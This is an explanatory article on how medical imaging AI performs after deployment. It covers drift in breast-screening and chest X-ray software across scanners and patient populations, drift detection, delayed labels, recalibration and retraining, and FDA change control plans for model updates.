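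| Recall rate | Screening service 1 | Screening service 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Software, original threshold | 11.3% | 12.3% |
| First reader, same period | 3.8% | 5.3% |
| Software, new threshold | 6.7% | 10.0% |
| First reader, same period | 4.7% | 4.7% |

Fewer than one woman in 100 had a cancer that screening detected, so nearly all the excess recalls were false alarms. The AUC did not reveal the problem, because it was 0.98, the same as in the team's earlier study of 115,973 women. The adjustment only partly worked. At service 2, the software's recall rate was still more than five percentage points above the first reader's, and the team wanted a gap of at most two.

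Kelly and colleagues suspect several causes, including newer scanners, stricter human readers and a different mix of cases. The evidence is strongest for the scanners. In the earlier study, the software recalled 10.9% of women imaged on a newer Hologic model and 6.3% of those imaged on an older one.

The effect on misses is much less certain. The London trial included only 73 screen-detected cancers, so an estimated sensitivity of around 90% would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points either way. The team relied on the recall rate because it was available immediately, but they can't tell from that rate alone whether a model has started to miss cancers or is reading healthier women's mammograms.

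### One threshold for three machines

Separate thresholds for each scanner help, but not always enough. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, ran a commercial system on 22,673 Swiss mammograms from three devices. They compared the best single threshold with the best threshold for each device:

| Device | Misses, shared threshold | Misses, own threshold | False alarms, shared threshold | False alarms, own threshold |
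|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 9.5% | 12.2% | 23.1% | 12.4% |
| Philips | 34.3% | 22.9% | 4.6% | 8.0% |
| GE | 9.5% | 9.5% | 22.4% | 16.9% |

With the shared threshold, the system missed 16% of cancers overall but more than a third of those on the Philips device. With separate thresholds, it flagged 12.7% of mammograms instead of 18.6% and found two more cancers in total. It still missed 8 of the 35 cancers on the Philips device. The maker had trained it mostly on images from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines, so the Philips images may have been unlike its training data.

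With only 35 cancers, the true miss rate on the Philips device could be between about 10% and 40%. Blum and colleagues also chose the thresholds using the same mammograms they used to measure the results, so the separate thresholds look somewhat better than they would on new patients. They conclude that hospitals may have to stop using such software on some devices.

### COVID-19 in chest X-rays

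In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) studied 239,235 chest X-rays taken before and after COVID-19 reached a three-site hospital system in Mississauga, Canada. Their model's average AUC across 14 findings barely changed during the first wave. A drift test that combined the images with the model's outputs raised an alarm, but late.

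The AUC and the alarm could both have been right, because the model may have recognised its 14 findings as well as before while having no output for the new disease. Average scores can also hide changes in the scores for individual findings. When the researchers changed the mix of patients from different hospital sites, average scores changed by less than 3%, but scores for some findings changed more.

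The drift test needed many images. With 4,000 in each batch, it detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but increases had to reach 30% for patients over 65 and 40% for male patients before it detected them. With 500 images, it never detected the increase in male patients. A small clinic may need months to collect 4,000 X-rays.

A monitor can also raise an alarm over a harmless change. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) altered the internal features of chest X-ray models in six ways that left the outputs unchanged, and a monitor of those features raised an alarm every time.

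### Labels that arrive years late

Britain screens women for breast cancer every three years, so Kelly and colleagues used 39 months of follow-up to decide who had been free of cancer. The software flagged 91.3% of the cancers that screening had found at the time, but only 54.1% of all those diagnosed within the 39 months. The first human reader caught 43.7% of the larger group. A hospital that checked the software after three months would have measured a rate close to 91.3%.

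Doctors' feedback arrives sooner but covers few cases. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) reports 638 ratings over 13 weeks at one installation, covering 14.9% of the reports the software returned. Clinicians approved of 78% of the reports they rated. If they mostly rated reports that struck them as very good or very bad, the approval rate may not hold for the unrated ones.

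Checking a random sample avoids that problem. In *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025) evaluated Google's software for diabetic eye disease on 4,537 patients drawn at random, after it had screened more than 600,000 patients in India. The software missed 3.0% of severe cases and raised false alarms on 3.6% of the others. It graded the missed cases as moderate disease, so none were graded as healthy. This is good evidence that a widely used model can work well after release, although a single check can't show whether its accuracy is changing.

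*Enhancing Diagnostic Accuracy of Lung Nodules in Chest Computed Tomography* (2025) followed another system for three years at one hospital. The share of modified nodule diagnoses was 7.2%, 8.4% and 6.1%, with no significant trend. This is mildly reassuring, but a modified diagnosis is only an indirect sign of a software error.

Hospitals could lose some of the labels they now have if software reports normal X-rays without a radiologist. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (2026) points out that the usual audits of radiologists' reports would no longer cover these X-rays, and suggests that radiologists read a random selection of those the software calls normal.

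### Recalibration and retraining

| Remedy | Data needed | What it cannot fix |
|---|---|---|
| Move the threshold | Recent scores and a target recall rate, plus labels to check for misses | Scores that no longer separate sick from healthy patients |
| Align the scores | About 250 to 500 unlabelled cases from each scanner and 1,000 reference cases | Poor separation, changed prevalence or changed definitions |
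| Retrain the model | Labelled images from the new conditions and separate test cases | Conditions for which no labels exist yet |

Aligning scores has an advantage over moving the threshold because it also restores calibration. In the experiments by Roschewitz and colleagues, the new scanner raised the calibration error from 0.13 to 0.29, and alignment brought it back to 0.14. A busy screening site can collect 500 cases in days.

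The method assumes that disease is about equally common in the old and new data. Alignment makes the software flag the same share of patients as before, however many have the disease. If that share is 6% and the software moves to a clinic where 10% of patients have cancer, it will miss at least 40% of the cancers. Roschewitz and colleagues therefore advise against automatic correction when nobody knows what caused the shift. If the hospital knows the new prevalence, it can resample the reference cases to match.

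Retraining can teach a model to separate cases that it now confuses, which neither form of recalibration can do. It can also add a new disease or definition, given enough correct labels. But when labels take three years to confirm, the newest labelled mammograms are at least three years old, so a retrained model may already be out of date on release if scanners have changed since. Kelly and colleagues expect threshold changes to be enough for moderate drift and retraining to be necessary after substantial changes in how scanners acquire images.

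A hospital can reduce the wait by comparing old and new equipment directly. *A guide for the deployment, validation, and accreditation of clinical digital pathology* (2026) recommends processing some tissue slides on both systems and checking whether the software produces the same results. The comparison requires no diagnosis, though it can't reveal errors that the software makes on both systems. The guide treats a new scanner model as a major change that calls for full re-validation.

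### Updates approved in advance

In the United States, a significant change to an AI medical device has traditionally required a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A predetermined change control plan lets the maker obtain permission for planned changes in advance. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan contain three things:

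- a description of the planned modifications
- the methods for developing, validating and implementing them
- an assessment of their impact

*Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a 2026 white paper, adds that the methods must include acceptance criteria set in advance. FDA reviews the plan together with the device. The maker can then release the modifications described in the plan without another marketing submission for each, but the plan does not cover other changes.

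The FDA finalised the guidance in December 2024. The current version dates from 18 August 2025, according to the National Law Review. It covers devices that reach the market through the 510(k), De Novo and PMA routes.

Fibresolve, a lung-scan system that helps doctors diagnose the scarring disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, shows how a plan works in practice. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes an update that added a second network and used each patient's age, sex and lung capacity. Several of the researchers work for the system's maker. The plan required the new version to meet the original targets of more than 30% sensitivity and 80% specificity. The test also had to rule out a drop of ten percentage points or more in either measure.

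On the same 300 patients, the update raised sensitivity from 41.0% to 44.6% and specificity from 86.6% to 88.0%. The two versions disagreed on ten patients. Judging by the totals, the update corrected eight errors and introduced two. The gain is too small to distinguish from chance, but the update passed because it only had to be about as good as the old version. The scans date from 2005 to 2018, so the test provides little evidence about today's scanners.

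*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports that only 28 of the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024 (16.7%) had such plans, including 15 in radiology. Most of those authorisations came before FDA finalised the guidance, so the share may have risen since. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) cites a finding that only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with FDA had a plan for surveillance after release.

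### Locked models and regular updates

A locked model doesn't change after approval, so the evidence the regulator reviewed applies to the version used on patients. *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* (2026) describes the concern that a model that keeps learning could diverge from the version the FDA reviewed. Locking also protects against regressions and gives radiologists time to learn where the software tends to fail.

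*Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2025) argues the opposite, that a single approval suits AI poorly because manufacturers can use new data to improve it. The scanner studies add a stronger reason, which is that a model's inputs can change even when the model is locked. The London software's recall rate was far too high even though nobody had changed the model.

Updating a model can improve some results and worsen others. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of the commercial system Transpara on 117,709 Norwegian screening examinations. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 689 of 737 screen-detected cancers, up from 642. It raised 58 cancers to that score but lowered 11 from it. It also gave the highest score to 963 of the 3,071 women whom radiologists had recalled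 but who had no cancer, up from 774.

Radiologists had already found all 737 of those cancers. The software could help more by flagging the 200 interval cancers, which doctors diagnosed after a screening that had not found them. The update raised 23 of these to the highest score and lowered 24 from it, so the number with that score was almost unchanged, at 89 instead of 90.

These results favour updating models in separate, tested releases over locking them permanently or letting them learn continuously. A hospital with an archive of confirmed cases can run the old and new versions on it before switching, and count the cancers that only the old version flags. The hospital also needs recent images from each of its scanners to set the new version's thresholds, because the archive may predate its current scanners.
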